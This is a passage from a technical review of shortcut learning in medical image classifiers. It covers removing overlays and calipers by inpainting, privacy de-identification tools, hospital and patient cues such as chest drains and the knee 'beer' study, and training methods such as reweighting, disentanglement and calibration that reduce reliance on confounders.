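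- **Black boxes:** They covered each connected piece of yellow with a rectangle.
- **Noise:** They replaced the yellow pixels with random values around the average brightness of the nearby tissue.
- **Bilinear interpolation:** They blended the brightness of the surrounding pixels across the gap.
- **Fast marching:** They used Telea's rule.
- **U-Net:** They trained a network to turn marked images into clean ones, using the interpolated images as the correct answers.
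- **GAN:** They trained a text-removal network, designed for everyday photographs, against a second network that tries to spot its output. For training pairs, they placed markings at random on interpolated images.

The table shows the average accuracy over ten training runs. The last column is for 9,056 scans from another country, none of which had overlays.

| Treatment of training images | Test images with overlays | Test images without overlays | Other country |
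|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Bilinear interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching (Telea) | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| U-Net | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |
| GAN | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

Every treatment raised accuracy on unmarked images from the same country by 6 to 8 points, and none significantly lowered it on marked images. Telea's rule did as well as the U-Net, which is unsurprising because the U-Net had learned to imitate interpolation and neither network had been trained on the tissue beneath a real caliper. The thyroid caliper remover was trained on real pairs, which may give it an advantage that this comparison could not show.

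Adding some clean images to the training set helped much less than cleaning the marked ones. When the team repeated the experiment with 23% of the training images free of overlays, accuracy on unmarked images rose only to 87.4% without treatment, compared with 92.5% to 94.7% with it.

None of the treatments improved accuracy on scans from the other country. With the mixed training set, the untreated networks scored 84.7% there and all the treated ones scored lower, significantly so for black boxes (80.9%) and the U-Net (81.3%). Part of the reason may be that about 47% of the foreign scans were "other", compared with 10% of the unmarked local ones. If missing calipers push a network towards "other", this would lower its accuracy on the local scans and raise it somewhat on the foreign ones. This explanation is a guess, because the paper gives only overall accuracy, but the result shows that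 removing a real shortcut does not necessarily improve accuracy on an external test.

### How removal can fail

Black boxes drawn over markings predict the disease as well as the markings did, because they appear on exactly the same images. Blacking out all the measurement marks in the BUSI breast images, for example, would leave boxes that separate lumps from normal breasts as well as the marks do now. The shape and position of the boxes can also reveal how the calipers were arranged. This may be why black boxes helped less than inpainting on the unmarked fetal images.

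If only marked images are masked, a network can use the masks to tell which images had markings. Masking unmarked images too, with masks copied from randomly chosen marked images, prevents this. Masking the same corner of every image also works. The problem is smaller when nearly every image has a marking to cover, as was probably the case for the limb radiographs in Yi's study.

A flat patch can also attract a network's attention, as the grey square did in the attention-head experiment. This is a reason to prefer inpainting when the area contains texture.

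Detectors miss faint text. In Kline and colleagues' test, the detected areas covered about 94% of the true text area on average, and about 15% of the detected area was not text. Suppose a marking appears on 60% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones, so that its presence alone predicts disease with an AUC of 0.70. If a detector removes 94% of the markings from both groups, the AUC falls to about 0.51. But the marking is still three times as common on diseased images as on healthy ones, so a network that relies on it could misjudge the images where it remains. The problem would be worse if most of the missed text came from one hospital that uses a pale font, because the remaining text would then identify that hospital.

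Traces of a marking can remain even when the detector finds it. *MedQA-MM* includes instructions for an image generator to remove arrows and boxes from medical pictures. If the first attempt fails, the follow-up instructions are to remove soft halos and "faint ghost strokes" without adding any new labels or arrows. Telea's rule carries no risk of adding them.

Inpainting can change the anatomy shown in an image. *Shape-Aware Masking for Inpainting in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes its deliberate use to erase lesions from brain scans and to add tumours to healthy brains. A tool that fills the gap left by a removed letter could do either by accident. The risk is greatest for calipers, because they touch the edge of the structure that the sonographer measured, where real pixels matter most for a network that outlines it.

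Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that such damage can impair detection. They trained a thyroid lesion detector on clean images. Of the boxes it drew, 77% were correct on clean test images, 78% on marked images, and only 66% on images inpainted by their own method. The repairs may have altered the lesions or left a texture that the detector identified as a lesion.

A network trained without markings may perform worse on marked images in the clinic. In the same figures, the markings did no harm, and Mikolaj and colleagues' networks also kept nearly all their accuracy on marked images. But an unfamiliar scale bar seemed able to disrupt a skin cancer classifier, so developers should not assume that unfamiliar markings are harmless. They can either run the same cleaning software in the clinic, which adds any damage from inpainting to each patient's image, or leave the images unchanged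 and test the network on marked and unmarked versions. For live ultrasound, cleaning makes the training images more like those in real use, which is consistent with the more stable organ outlines that Lin, Weng and colleagues obtained.

Finally, doctors sometimes need the marking. When the header does not give the side, the lead letter may be the only record of it in the file. Filice and Frantz cite an analysis of 210 adverse events reported in the US veterans' health system, of which 65 were procedures on the wrong side. A few diagnoses also depend on the letter. For example, a chest with the heart on the right looks much like a mirrored image of an ordinary chest. Developers should therefore erase markers only from the training copy and record the side separately. Kline and colleagues' software saves all the text it removes to a table, so users can restore what they need.

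### Why privacy tools leave shortcuts behind

Hospitals usually remove text to protect patients, and most of the available software has that goal. A shortcut does not have to identify anyone. Truong and colleagues followed US privacy guidelines in dividing text into 16 categories, and classed side markers, hospital names, scanner details, diagnoses and the names of staff as harmless. Other tools do remove hospital names, but the general conflict remains:

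| Text in the image | Identifies the patient? | Possible shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name or number | Yes | Unlikely, since it differs for every patient |
| Letter R in one hospital's style | No | Yes, it can identify the hospital |
| "PORTABLE" or "SEMI-UPRIGHT" | No | Yes, it suggests a patient too ill to stand |
| Calipers | No | Yes, they show that someone found something to measure |
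| Written diagnosis | No | Yes, it can give away the answer |

Some privacy software is designed to leave harmless text in the image. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a program that reads all the text in the image and compares it with the sensitive details in the header. A side marker such as "R" matches none of these details, so it would stay in the image. NEMA's standard allows the removal of all burned-in text, but warns that this may sacrifice useful information.

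The largest recent benchmark gives little evidence about erasing text from pixels. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which ten teams cleaned scans from 322 patients, with overall scores from 97.91% to 99.93%. Only 15 of the 581,265 scored actions involved hiding text in the pixels, and nearly all the rest concerned the header. The team with the highest overall score failed 11 of those 15, while four teams failed none. According to *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025), the organisers added burned-in details to only a few images because such details are rare in most types of scan.

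Pei and colleagues show one output in which a date of birth was still visible and another in which the software had altered the anatomy. They also count it as an error that a program erased the word "SEMI-UPRIGHT". That is an error when the goal is privacy, but someone trying to remove shortcuts would want the word erased. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* calls better removal of burned-in patient details the team's most pressing unsolved problem, and says progress requires a larger collection of real examples.

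### Checking the result

The usual privacy check is to run character recognition again after the text has been removed. In *Masking Is Not Enough*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) stamped invented patient details on images from three sets of medical questions, then covered the details with black boxes. Two recognition programs recovered at most 0.05% of the words and numbers from the masked images, but they had recovered only 38% and 41% before masking. Because the programs missed more than half of the text when it was visible, their failure to find text afterwards doesn't show that it was all removed, especially if the same kind of software chose what to erase. The researchers warn that any text the software misses stays in the picture.

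The same study compared black boxes with learned inpainting. Medical vision-language models answered 61.9% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the text in place, 61.7% with boxes over it, and about 64% with inpainted images. The boxes therefore did little harm. One inpainting network had its skip connections removed in case they carried strokes of the letters into the repaired area, but this version did not clearly leak less text.

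A more direct check for shortcuts is to train a small classifier to predict whether an image originally had a marking. It should see only fixed-size squares, cut from the areas where markings were removed and from matching areas in images that never had one. If it does clearly better than chance, traces remain. The two groups of images should have the same diagnosis and come from the same hospital. Otherwise, the classifier could succeed by recognising the tissue, since calipers are placed on lumps.

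A result near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test uses many squares. With 100 squares of each kind, chance can move the AUC by about 0.08 in either direction, and with 1,000 of each by about 0.025. The classifier may also be too weak to detect a trace that a larger network would use, so more than one design is worth trying.

A second classifier should try to predict the diagnosis from the treated region alone. Yi's labels-only network was a test of this kind, run before removal. For a corner that contains no anatomy, the result after removal should be close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. If it is not, the region may still contain another sign of the hospital, such as background brightness. Where calipers mark a lump, the tissue itself predicts the diagnosis, so the result should be compared with the result for the same region in images saved before the calipers were added.

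### A procedure for dataset builders

1. Keep the original files. Copy the side, the view and any other text that may be needed into a separate table.
2. Delete text and graphics stored outside the pixels before exporting the images.
3. Look through a random sample from each hospital, machine and diagnosis, and list every kind of overlay. Count how often each appears with each diagnosis.
4. Mask fixed screen areas in the same way on every image. Use a colour threshold where the marks have a constant colour, character recognition for words, and a trained detector for single letters and calipers.
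5. Measure how many marks the detectors miss, separately for each hospital and diagnosis, on images that people have labelled by hand.
6. Widen each mask by a few pixels. Use Telea's rule for thin marks, and try a learned method if there are real pairs of marked and unmarked images to train it on. Set aside images whose marks cover something important.
7. Apply the same treatment, at randomly copied positions, to images that had no marks.
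8. Ask a clinician to compare treated images with the originals, and measure the repair error inside the masks only.
9. Try to predict the original marking, and then the diagnosis, from the treated regions. Return to step 4 if either prediction succeeds where it should not.
10. Train the diagnostic network and test it on marked, unmarked and cleaned versions of the same images, including images from another hospital. Use the same cleaning in the clinic as in the version that performs best.

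## Hospital and treatment cues that survive text removal

Radiographs still contain cues to the hospital and the patient's treatment after all text is erased. In the pneumonia study, a network could identify the NIH as the source from most individual regions of a typical NIH radiograph, and few of those regions can have contained text. A network trained on images without text can therefore still learn which hospital has more disease. It can also learn from the tubes and wires that doctors place in a patient, and from signs of the patient's age or sex.

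### Recognising the source from heart and lung tissue

In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), researchers blacked out everything in chest radiographs, including any text, except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them. They also standardised the brightness of each image. A convolutional network still identified the dataset an image came from 98.96% of the time.

Markers in the corner cannot explain this, but several other differences between hospitals could. Detectors add different patterns of fine noise, and manufacturers' software sharpens edges and adjusts contrast in different ways. Technologists frame the chest more or less tightly. The chest looks different when patients lie in bed than when they stand, and one hospital's patients may be older or sicker than another's. The edge of the blacked-out area also shows the size and shape of the lungs. The experiment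 does not distinguish between these explanations.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could also identify almost perfectly whether a whole radiograph came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH set or PadChest. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Images from all four datasets can contain text, but the heart-and-lung experiment suggests that a network could do this without the text. If one dataset supplies most of the images in such a test, a network can reach high accuracy by always naming that dataset. For this reason, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) balances three mammogram collections during training and averages the accuracy over them.

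Measuring the effect of image processing alone requires varying it while keeping the patients the same. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) with a Gaussian filter, which reduces noise by blending each pixel with its neighbours. They filtered a quarter of their radiographs at one strength and the rest at another, then trained a network to identify which strength each image had received. Its AUC was 0.98 for the easiest pair of strengths, 0.85 for a harder pair and 0.73 for the hardest.

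They then made the filter match the diagnosis of heart failure in every training image, but not in the test images. For the two easier pairs, the network diagnosed heart failure significantly worse than one trained without this link. Both networks learned from the same radiographs, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. Lossy compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, might leave a similar trace, but few studies have directly measured how much it matters.

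Such cues are hard to audit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing patient groups defined by clinical records misses failures tied to signal properties, which those records do not log. A hospital can easily compare a model's results for men and women, but it may have no record of which images received stronger smoothing.

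### Beer, refried beans and knee radiographs

*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of five clinical centres a knee radiograph came from. The radiographs were from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project. Patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict how a patient would fare.

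In a study published in December 2024, the group trained networks to predict from knee radiographs alone which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The data were more than 25,000 radiographs of 4,789 patients, who reported their own diets when they joined the project.

By the earlier formula, a single marking could produce an AUC of 0.73 only if it were 46 percentage points more common among patients who avoid beer than among the others. No single cue is likely to be that closely tied to avoiding beer, so the network probably combined several, such as the centre, the machine and the patient's sex.

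When a network predicts arthritis from a knee radiograph, a high AUC may come from the joint, from shortcuts or from both. A target with no expected effect on the knee, such as whether the patient eats beans, removes this ambiguity. A network that predicts it must be using cues only indirectly linked to diet. The test can therefore reveal that a dataset contains such cues before anyone has guessed what they are.

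The team also removed variables such as the machine's manufacturer and the site, but the networks still found other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the attempts to remove cues "only marginally successful" but doesn't report how far the AUCs fell. A network could even learn to predict the year a radiograph was taken.

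Some of the signal for beer drinking could come from real anatomy, even though predicting it from a knee image has no medical basis. Men and women may drink different amounts of beer, and their knees differ in size. The researchers also caution that a network's ability to learn a variable shows only potential, since a network trained for another task may not use it. The AUC for beer therefore doesn't measure how much an arthritis network relies on shortcuts.

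Anyone who reuses the test should split the images by patient, because this collection has about five radiographs per patient. A second run with the labels shuffled among patients would check the split. If the AUC of that run is still clearly above 0.5, the test images are not independent of the training images.

### Diagnosing chest disease with the lungs hidden

In *Mask of truth* (journal version 2025), Sourget and colleagues trained and tested diagnostic networks on images with a black rectangle over the lungs. The networks still beat both chance and a simple model that used no image.

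Sourget and colleagues report that networks trained on whole radiographs detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were hidden and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. When they showed a rectangular area around the lungs instead of the exact outline, the AUC rose to 0.91.

These three figures may have an explanation other than a shortcut. The fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so a mask that follows the lung's edge can remove the fluid from the lungs-only image and leave it in the image without lungs. The rectangle brings it back. This explanation fits pneumonia less well because pneumonia lies inside the lung, yet the networks still did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Their AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the growing mask covered the whole picture.

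Lungs-only scores could also be lower because a network trained on whole radiographs has never seen lungs surrounded by black. Removing the surroundings may lower performance even when the network uses no shortcuts. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that tight lung masks consistently reduced performance and that looser ones reduced it less, which it attributes to the loss of useful context.

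Neither point explains why networks trained and tested without lungs did so well. They may have used medically relevant features, such as parts of the heart or fluid outside the mask, but they may also have used the patient's posture, a tube or the mask itself. A mask that exactly covers a collapsed lung still shows its outline, and a rectangular mask still shows the lung's size and position.

The team's eye photographs show that the size of a mask can reveal the diagnosis. They trained one network on images showing only the optic disc, and its AUC of 0.78 for glaucoma seemed to reflect proper use of the anatomy. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. Disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so a network can use the correct part of the image and still rely on the wrong property.

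Sourget and colleagues also gave masked radiographs to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. The networks therefore probably used something that doctors do not, although the resident also had trouble reading whole images without knowing the beam's direction.

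The external test on NIH radiographs cannot show whether the networks had learned shortcuts specific to the Spanish hospital. Networks trained with the rectangle over the lungs performed near chance (AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58), as would be expected if they relied on such shortcuts. But the team tested them on whole images, which they had not been trained on, and networks trained only on lungs did little better (0.51 to 0.67, depending on the mask and the condition).

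Some cues were easy to recognise. In one image, a SHAP heatmap for an enlarged heart highlighted the patient's pacemaker as well as the heart.

### Chest drains

The chest drain, which lets out the air trapped around a collapsed lung, is the standard example of a device that acts as a shortcut. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on NIH radiographs. A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs the network had missed and noticed that many had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and the team calculated the AUC separately for patients with and without a drain.

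In 2022, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. Each test set had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. In the "mixed" set, half of the collapsed-lung images showed a drain.

| Study and test images | All or mixed cases | Cases with drains | Cases without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
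| Replication, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Replication, NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

In the replication, training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 raised all the CheXpert scores, but the gap between cases with and without drains narrowed only from 0.10 to 0.08.

In the original test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients already treated. The network performed worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

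Only part of the gap comes from the drain, because the two groups of patients also differ. Doctors often leave a small lung collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see. Erasing the drain from an image and rerunning the network would separate the two effects, but the drain may cross the lung, and filling in the erased area could alter the part of the image that shows the collapse.

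The size of the gap also depends on the choice of healthy images. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP on NIH images, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Their group with drains included 10,494 images without a collapsed lung that software had labelled as showing a drain. If every image in a group shows a drain, a network cannot use drains to rank them. A network that relied on drains could therefore show a small gap in this comparison and a large one in the replication, where only diseased patients had drains. The drain labels are also unreliable, which makes the result harder to interpret.

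In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested MedCLIP and five similar models without further training. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a prevalence-adjusted measure of precision when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains. CXR-CLIP was the exception, but this is little evidence that it doesn't rely on drains, because its AUC for collapsed lungs on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, which is worse than chance.

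A network's reliance on chest drains can also look like a bias against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a network detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than the other. Drains were not equally common in men and women, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced how often drains appeared in each group. Adjusting only the numbers of men and women might not have revealed the cause.

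### How a drain differs from a hospital's letter

Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so the drain is a result of the disease. The letter L that a hospital puts on its images is not caused by anything in the lungs, and it predicts disease only because that hospital's patients are more often ill.

The link between letter and disease can vanish at another hospital, so an external test may expose it, and equalising prevalence between hospitals removes it. But doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains may pass an external test, and equalising prevalence doesn't remove the link. In the replication, networks trained on Stanford's images still did better on NIH patients with drains than on those without.

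A drain is also real evidence that a patient recently had a collapsed lung, and a doctor would take it into account. But a drain is inserted after the diagnosis, so a network meant to find new cases will see patients who don't have one yet. A network that monitors recovery will see drains routinely and must judge whether the lung has re-expanded. Ink around a mole and calipers on a lump have the same timing problem, but a technologist can't leave a drain out of the image because it is part of the treatment.

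### Sex, age and other attributes of the patient

Cues can also come from the patient's body. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to predict patient attributes from chest radiographs in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a set from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. The table gives the AUCs.

| Attribute | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
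| Older than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Insurance leaves no mark on the chest, so it resembles the beer target. Here the researchers could test a likely explanation, the patient's age. Age alone predicted Medicaid insurance with an AUC of 0.70, as well as the radiograph did, so the network may have estimated age. Age alone predicted marriage with an AUC of 0.58, which leaves part of that result unexplained.

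To see whether networks use such attributes, the team built training sets in which one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, if every patient with heart failure is a woman and every other patient is a man, the labels for "heart failure" and "female" are identical, so a network can achieve the same loss whether it detects an enlarged heart or breast tissue. The test set had no such link. For comparison, the team trained other networks on sets of similar size in which the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated.

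The link with sex lowered the AUC for heart failure in the Michigan patients from 0.81 to 0.66. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Links with age, body mass index, race, insurance and marital status also reduced performance. The link with a pacemaker did not, but few patients had one and the estimate is imprecise.

A perfect link is the worst case. If women made up 60% of the diseased patients and 45% of the others, sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.575, and a network would gain much less from it. Learning some links can also be useful. Pneumonia is more common in older people at most hospitals, so using age may make a network more accurate, as long as later patients follow the same pattern.

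A network can encode a patient attribute even when a test fails to find it. In Sourget and colleagues' comparison of CLIP-type models, a linear probe on MedCLIP's output recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of only 0.59, but a small neural network reached 0.94 on the same output. Two-dimensional plots of the models' outputs showed no clear pattern for sex, race or age, although the small networks could recover all three.

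Inpainting cannot remove a patient's age or sex from a radiograph, so Jabbour and colleagues propose changing how the network learns rather than altering the image.

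## Training methods that reduce reliance on markings

When developers cannot remove a marking from an image, they can change the training so that relying on it no longer lowers the loss. The right method depends on what they know about the marking and the disease.

### When every image has a label for the marking

The simplest method gives some images more weight than others, so that the marking no longer predicts the diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 1,000 radiographs, of which 200 show a disease. A marking appears on 60% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones, so by the earlier formula it predicts the disease with an AUC of 0.70. Each image gets the weight

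w = (images with the same diagnosis × images with the same marking status) / (all images × images with both).

This is the number of images the group would have if marking and diagnosis were unrelated, divided by the number it actually has.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 120 images, weight 0.47 | 80 images, weight 1.80 | 200 |
| Healthy | 160 images, weight 1.40 | 640 images, weight 0.90 | 800 |
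| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

For marked diseased images, the weight is 200 × 280 / (1,000 × 120), or 0.47. After weighting, the diseased images count as 56 marked and 144 unmarked, and the healthy images count as 224 marked and 576 unmarked. The marking is now on 28% of each group, so the marking alone predicts disease with an AUC of 0.50, and the prevalence is still 20%. The developer can multiply each image's loss by its weight or draw images for training in proportion to the weights.

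Weighting cannot make up for a group that has no images, such as normal breasts with measurement marks in the BUSI ultrasound set. If a group has only a few images, training repeats them many times and the network may memorise them.

Developers can add copies of the marking to unmarked training images. Adding them at random to half of the unmarked images in both classes would halve the difference between the classes and lower the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60. Adding them to every unmarked image would remove the link between marking and class, but would leave no unmarked images to learn from. In this example, it is better to add them to half of the unmarked healthy images only, so that 60% of each class is marked. The copies must look real, or the network can learn to tell them from the originals. In Yao and colleagues' thyroid study, removing some real marks and adding false ones helped less on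 unmarked images than inpainting did.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

More elaborate methods also use labels for the marking, but try to keep information about it out of the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several of them. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Another was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with a deliberately applied filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail as the confounder. In both training sets, the misleading association between confounder and diagnosis held in 95% of the images.

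Most of the networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis (z₁) and two for the confounder (z₂). Their loss was

L = L_classification + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where the first term is the average cross-entropy for the two predictions, D measures how closely z₁ and z₂ are related, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The benchmark tried three versions of D:

- Distance correlation checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. It is zero only if the two are independent.
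- Mutual information also measures dependence. A small extra network estimates it by comparing real pairs of z₁ and z₂ with pairs taken from different images.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall spread of values in z₁ with that in z₂.

The adversarial method instead predicts both the disease and the confounder from the same features. A second classifier learns to predict the confounder, while the main network learns to diagnose the disease and make the second classifier fail. The main network's loss is L_disease − λ L_confounder.

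The table shows AUCs on test images where the researchers removed or reversed the link. "Oversampling" means drawing the rare combinations more often, as in the weighting example.

| Training method | Fluid, link removed | Fluid, link reversed | Drusen, link reversed | Minutes to train, fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
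| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 |

On the radiographs, oversampling alone did about as well as any other method in the table and took the least time. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation to oversampling raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, although the result for oversampling alone varied a lot between training runs. Müller and Berens found that the combination was the most consistent across their datasets.

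The researchers suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did poorly because it is sensitive to how the values are distributed. A simpler reason may be that the formula tests whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, and two exact copies would pass that test despite being completely dependent. When the researchers combined this method with oversampling on the eye scans, a simple classifier could detect the filter from either half with 96% accuracy, as one would expect if the halves had become alike.

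Oversampling reduced but did not eliminate the use of the confounder. In the radiograph network, a simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from z₁ 67% of the time, compared with 85% after ordinary training, 54% with distance correlation added, and 50% by chance.

None of the methods helped much when the misleading link was moderate. On the eye scans, they clearly helped only when about 90% or more of the filtered training images showed drusen, though some methods helped on the radiographs at 70% to 85%. Drusen may be so easy to detect that relying on the filter would have barely improved the network's predictions, since even ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.99 on unfiltered scans.

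### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct a trained network's output without changing the network itself. They used chest drains as the test case. In their training data, about 75% of patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. A network whose probabilities match these data will give higher scores to images with drains, even when the lungs look the same.

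The correction converts each score r to the value it would have if both groups had the same prevalence:

r′ = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)].

Here π_g is the prevalence in the patient's group and π* is the shared prevalence, such as 50%. Suppose a patient with a drain scores 0.60 and a patient without one scores 0.40. With the prevalences above, the corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.67, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher. In practice, the researchers fitted a separate calibration curve for each group, using validation images weighted to the same prevalence.

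On CheXpert images, the uncorrected network almost perfectly separated diseased patients with drains from healthy patients without them (AUC 0.995), but its AUC was only 0.23 when the diseased patients had no drains and the healthy patients did. After the correction, the AUC was 0.73 in both comparisons. The network had therefore retained useful information about the lungs, even though drains had dominated its scores. The harmonic mean of the two corrected AUCs was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a method that retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.

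These figures are imprecise because the test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. Chance could move an AUC of 0.73 by about 0.14 in either direction. The correction can also go too far. For MedImageInsight, a foundation model, the AUC was 0.90 on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.64 on images with only one of them. After correction, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.89, respectively, which suggests that the model now treated a drain as evidence against the disease.

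A correction like this does not change how patients are ranked within a group, so it cannot make a network better at finding collapsed lungs among patients without drains. Kina and Petersen also tested a version that, during training, penalises differences in average score between images with and without drains, separately for diseased and healthy patients. This version can change the ranking within a group, and it does not require knowing at test time whether a drain is present.

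The correction after training does need that information for every new patient. This would be practical for lead letters, because detectors find nearly all of them. The correction also needs enough diseased images in each group to fit a curve. In the Spanish radiographs that Pedersen and colleagues used, only six of the 8,691 validation images from one make of scanner showed a collapsed lung.

Labelling the markings can take a lot of work, though software can reduce it. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. On its test set, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate overall. But according to Pedersen and colleagues, NEATX, the hand-labelled collection used for the detector, contains only patients with a collapsed lung. The test therefore does not show how well the detector works on other patients,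 and errors on those patients would distort the weights for half of the table.

### When a small clean set exists

For their skewed heart failure data, in which an attribute such as age matched the diagnosis, Jabbour and colleagues propose learning the image features from a different task. The method has two stages:

1. Train the whole network to recognise pneumonia, using patients in whom pneumonia has no link with the attribute.
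2. Freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer to recognise heart failure from the misleading data.

The last layer can only combine features the network has already learned. If those features describe fluid in the lungs better than they describe age, the layer can't easily use age as a shortcut. For data skewed by age, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.66 (uncertainty range 0.54 to 0.77) with ordinary training to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). Both figures are uncertain because the test set had only 111 images or studies.

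Retraining more of the network made the results worse. The method also depends on the first task being largely free of the shortcut. When the researchers linked their smoothing filters strongly to pneumonia as well, performance with the two most easily detected filters fell close to that of ordinary training. A weak link did much less harm. The two diseases must also share visible features, as pneumonia and heart failure do.

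Another method uses a clean set of images for the target disease itself. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained a "teacher" network on clean images (20% of the training set) and used it to guide a "student" network trained on the remaining images, which contained a shortcut.

Linear probes in both networks estimate the probability of disease at each depth. The student's loss is

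L = L_cross-entropy + Σ αᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at layer i, αᵢ is the weight for that layer, and KL measures how far apart they are. The sum also includes the final output. If the teacher gives a diseased image a probability of 0.60, a student that uses a shortcut to reach 0.95 lowers its cross-entropy by 0.46. But it also adds 0.33, before weighting, at every layer where it is that confident.

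The researchers tested three shortcuts separately, adding each to every diseased training image: faint random noise over the whole picture, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a random place. The noise raised confidence in early layers, and the squares raised it in late layers. The table shows AUCs for detecting collapsed lungs in CheXpert. In the "shortcut" test, the planted feature was equally common in both classes. The outside test used clean images from MIMIC-CXR.

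| Planted shortcut | Test | Trained on clean images | Ordinary training with shortcut | Student guided by teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shortcut | 0.709 | 0.489 | 0.689 |
| Noise | Clean | 0.754 | 0.491 | 0.741 |
| Noise | Outside | 0.737 | 0.461 | 0.733 |
| Fixed square | Shortcut | 0.755 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| Fixed square | Clean | 0.754 | 0.599 | 0.749 |
| Fixed square | Outside | 0.737 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
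| Random square | Shortcut | 0.752 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| Random square | Clean | 0.754 | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| Random square | Outside | 0.737 | 0.688 | 0.763 |

The network trained on clean images is the benchmark for perfect removal, and the student performed almost as well or slightly better. The guidance has to include the network's intermediate layers. Matching only the final outputs lowered the AUC for the fixed square from about 0.75 to 0.64 on the shortcut test. Matching five of the 17 intermediate layers worked about as well as matching them all.

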